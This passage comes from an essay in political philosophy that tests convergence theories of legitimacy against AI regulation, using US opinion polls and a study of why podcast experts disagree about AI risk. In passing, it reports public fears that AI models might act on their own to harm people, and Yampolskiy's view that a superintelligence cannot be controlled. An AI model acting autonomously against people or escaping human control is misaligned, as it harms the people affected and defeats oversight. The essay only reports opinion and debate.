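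The objection also does not show that laws justified by convergence are illegitimate. A country might value collective self-government very highly and still be entitled to enforce a law that every citizen had sufficient reason to accept. But as Weithman points out, such a country may lack collective self-government, and people who care about it have a reason to look for shared arguments as well as private ones. The coalition's members experienced a little of it when they wrote the Declaration together in New Orleans, but the rest of the country, on whom they want to impose the Declaration, did not.

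### Agreeing on a criticism

People can cooperate with even less in common when they aren't proposing a rule. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling the AI developer Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter *AISN #86* (November 2026).

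The signatories complain that Anthropic warns against AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also object that in February the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A safety researcher and an accelerationist can both find this inconsistent, but the researcher would like the company to stop racing, while the accelerationist might prefer it to stop issuing warnings that encourage politicians to regulate.

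The researcher and the accelerationist don't need to share reasons or know what the other will do next, because signing the statement commits them to nothing further. The statement doesn't need public justification either, since criticising a company coerces nobody. But if Congress responded by requiring developers like Anthropic to hold a licence, the researcher might welcome the rule, while the accelerationist might prefer no rule at all. A senator who cited all 1,000 signatures as support for her licensing bill would be counting some people who oppose it.

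## What opinion polls show about citizens' reasons

Polls are a better guide to public opinion than a list of signatures, because pollsters question people who have never campaigned about AI. Three American polls from September 2026 found wide support for slower development or stricter rules. A rule passes the convergence test if each citizen has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no rule, and some poll questions address this much more directly than others.

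### Three polls from September 2026

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Supporters of both parties mostly agreed on these two aims. Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to stress harm to the environment.

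The 22-point gap between the parties on speed may partly reflect how or when the pollster asked. In a poll that YouGov (2026) ran from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of only five points.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But they are optimistic about scientific advances from AI, and want to slow its development without stopping it.

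The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Most (86%) said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% said they should not. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). Both groups could want safety standards for different reasons, and the convergence view allows this kind of agreement.

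The question about speed has little bearing on the convergence test because it doesn't mention a rule. The programmer from the earlier example, who opposes all three proposed rules, could think that AI is developing too fast and still not want the state to regulate it. Almost anyone could also agree that humans should stay in control of AI, including people who think this will happen without a new law. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is more useful because it includes a requirement and one of its drawbacks.

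### How people rank a ban, a milder rule and no rule

Quinnipiac also offered people four views on what AI companies should do, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. These figures show only first choices. A person who chose slowing down might still prefer a complete stop to no rule, or might think a stop would be the worst outcome.

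The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) offers better evidence because respondents chose between two options at a time, as in Gaus's procedure. The Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026 and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points. The first option was mandatory standards requiring companies to guard their most advanced models against extreme risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The second was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The third was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did.

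| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Standards beat no regulation among both Democrats (82% chose them) and Republicans (77%).

The six fictional citizens in the earlier example produced the same order, but all of them preferred licensing to no rule. Among these voters, 8% chose no regulation over standards, as the programmer would.

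The totals also limit how many people can hold each ranking. If voters' answers fit consistent rankings, at least 78 + 63 − 100 = 41% of them put no regulation last. Between 17% and 25% prefer no regulation to at least one of the two rules. The share is 17% if everyone who rejected standards also rejected the ban, and 25% if nobody rejected both.

Twice as many people preferred no regulation to the ban as preferred no regulation to standards. This fits Gaus's claim that more coercive laws tend to be harder to justify to everyone. The ban in the poll question was temporary, so the permanent one in the Sanders and Casar bill might well have had more opponents.

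The AI Policy Institute found a similar pattern when it asked about local data centres. Only 6% preferred a data centre without AI rules to one with them, but 21% preferred a data centre without AI rules to a ban, while 57% preferred the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with rules, support for the ban fell to 38%, and more people preferred the data centre. A pollster could therefore report that voters want to ban data centres or that they don't, depending on the alternative offered. The comparison with no rule comes first in the convergence test.

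People may also accept several rules at once. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. Because these shares total far more than 100%, at least a third of the sample must have supported both. For a convergence theorist, this overlap is more encouraging than if many people had named either policy as their first choice, because it suggests that many who want one rule could accept the other.

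International rules divide people more. Fox News surveyed 1,002 registered voters between 15 and 18 May 2026 and found that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate its AI regulation with other countries, while 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. A treaty that bound China might answer the security hawk's objection to a ban, but some of the 49% could object to the treaty itself.

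### Why no majority is large enough

Suppose Congress passed a law requiring the independent safety standards that 86% of Quinnipiac's sample supported. The 9% who opposed them would represent more than 23 million of America's roughly 260 million adults. If even one of those people had sufficient reason, after thinking it through, to prefer no rule, the law would fail the convergence test. The same would be true at 99.9% support, because the test requires that every citizen have sufficient reason to prefer the law to no rule, and a poll measures only the proportion who support it.

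A poll also could not show that a law had passed the test. Suppose all 2,140 people in the AP-NORC sample had supported some rule. If the share of objectors in the country were *s*, the chance that a random sample of that size would include none of them would be (1 − *s*)²¹⁴⁰. That chance is still 5% when *s* is 0.14%, or about 360,000 adults. Even a unanimous poll could therefore miss hundreds of thousands of people with a possible defeater.

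A poll's sample may also omit people the rule coerces. An American poll on export controls would not include a Malaysian woman who wants to rent her data centre to a Chinese company, even though she could face American penalties for doing so.

Under the consensus view, a majority has more authority, and the 86% could impose the safety standards on the 9% if officials defended those standards with public reasons.

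### From survey answers to considered reasons

The test of legitimacy concerns people's considered reasons, which few can work out during a phone call, so the law isn't illegitimate just because 9% told a pollster they oppose it.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to get closer to considered opinion by presenting arguments before asking for a verdict. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the results from 1,202 adults surveyed online between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents considered a proposal to make AI programs pass tests before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. They rated five arguments for it and five against.

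Respondents considered ten arguments about the testing proposal. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against convincing. At least 43% must have been convinced by both the first argument in favour and the first argument against. In the end, 79% favoured testing and 20% opposed it.

The researchers also asked people to rate how acceptable the proposed rule was from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Only 15% rated it below 5, so at least 5% of the sample opposed the rule but found it tolerable. Among independents the figure was at least 14%, since 37% opposed the rule and only 23% rated it below 5. These people resemble the businessman who hates paperwork but would rather fill in the forms than do without the law, except that some of them may still prefer to have no rule at all.

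The whole questionnaire took about 20 minutes, which may be enough to understand a proposal for testing loan software but is hardly enough to form a considered view on superintelligence. Experience with AI may not help much either. One of the researchers behind surveys of 5,154 adults in July 2026 concluded that using AI raises people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge (Rutgers University, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026).

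Pollsters sometimes ask for reasons directly. In March 2026 a Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults about data centres, and Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% opposed having one in their community. Of these opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, so at least 36% cited both. If a law made data centres pay for their own power, those people would still have a reason to object. The household in the earlier example, which cares only about its bills and would lose its whole reason for supporting a moratorium, may be less typical than it seemed.

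Interviews show that one person can have several kinds of reason. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. According to Fortune, he imagines self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity. Both worries depend on predictions about what AI will do, so someone who shared them might change his mind about a restriction if he came to doubt the predictions.

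### What people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

The extent to which better information would bring people together depends on what divides them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines this question using the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures.

The researchers used language models to go through 493 episodes and extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind each conclusion. The models sorted the premises into five types:

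- claims about current facts
- forecasts
- beliefs about what causes what
- definitions
- value judgments

The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic, including conclusions from guests who had never met. For each pair that conflicted, the models identified the premises that could not both be true. They also picked out the root disagreements, which did not depend on any other disagreement.

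| Topic | Causes | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| Jobs | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| Human relationships | 42% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The percentages are average shares of root disagreements, except that the 33% for values in the last row is a share of all disagreements about relationships. (Definitions account for most of what is missing.)

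On existential risk, for example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about what will happen and why. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently and that humanity would get no second chance.

Values matter more in disputes about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness, and Andrew Huberman, who prefers human company, disagree about whether an artificial companion can provide what people value in a human one, but they don't dispute the measured effects on loneliness. Even on this topic, causal disagreements were the most common kind. Values were a source of disagreement somewhat more often than their share of the premises would predict, but the difference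 was not statistically significant, with only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions to compare.

Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgments and may have missed others. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which experts who disagreed about AI risk discussed it for months, which gave them plenty of time to bring up unstated values. That project also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes.

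The study covers podcast guests' arguments about AI risk. The guests know far more about AI than most citizens do, and the convergence test is about laws, not risk. Two people can agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and still rank a ban differently because one of them cares more about liberty. The programmer's defeater also rests on a value, since no forecast would show that he is wrong to want freedom from supervision. Disputes about restrictions may therefore depend more on values than disputes about risk do.

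### What better information would change

The podcast guests know most of the relevant facts and still disagree, so an idealised citizen who knew as much as they do could side with either LeCun or Yampolskiy. Moderate idealisation could settle a great deal if people disagreed mainly about current facts.

More discussion might not bring citizens much closer to agreement. The experts in the earlier project hardly changed their positions relative to one another after months of it, and Gaus asks only for a respectable amount of reasoning from each citizen. A theorist therefore can't assume that every sceptic about extinction would come to support a ban, or that every supporter would come to doubt it.

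Time may resolve more objections than discussion does, since forecasts about jobs or the pace of AI can turn out to be right or wrong. A sceptic who expects slow progress may have sufficient reason to reject a pause in 2026 but lose that reason in 2028 if progress is fast. The pause could then become legitimate without any change in its text or in anyone's values. New evidence would be less likely to remove objections to a law against AI companions. A man who thinks an artificial friend is a real friend could accept every finding about the effects on loneliness and still prefer no such law.

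Better information can also remove support. Suppose that 90 of 100 citizens favour a safety rule and ten would prefer no rule. After studying the evidence, eight of the ten objectors change their minds because they had misunderstood what the rule requires. But four of the 90 supporters also change their minds. They had expected AI to take their jobs within a year, but now they think that is unlikely and the rule is not worthwhile. Support has risen to 94, but six people now prefer no rule, including four whom a poll would originally have counted as supporters. A legislator who questioned only the original ten objectors would miss four of the six people with defeaters.

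It is hard to predict whether information would raise or lower support overall. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, 93% of people with postgraduate education favoured testing, compared with 75% of those who had not gone beyond high school. This gap may mean that knowledge increases support, but highly educated people also tend to have higher incomes and different jobs, so they may have more to gain from testing or less to lose.

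Moderate idealisation applies to a restriction's supporters as well as its opponents, though supporters may be tempted to put a sceptic's doubts down to ignorance while taking a worried citizen's fears at face value. If some of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival were thinking mainly of *The Terminator*, a theorist has to ask whether they would still want the rule after reading LeCun's arguments as well as Yampolskiy's.
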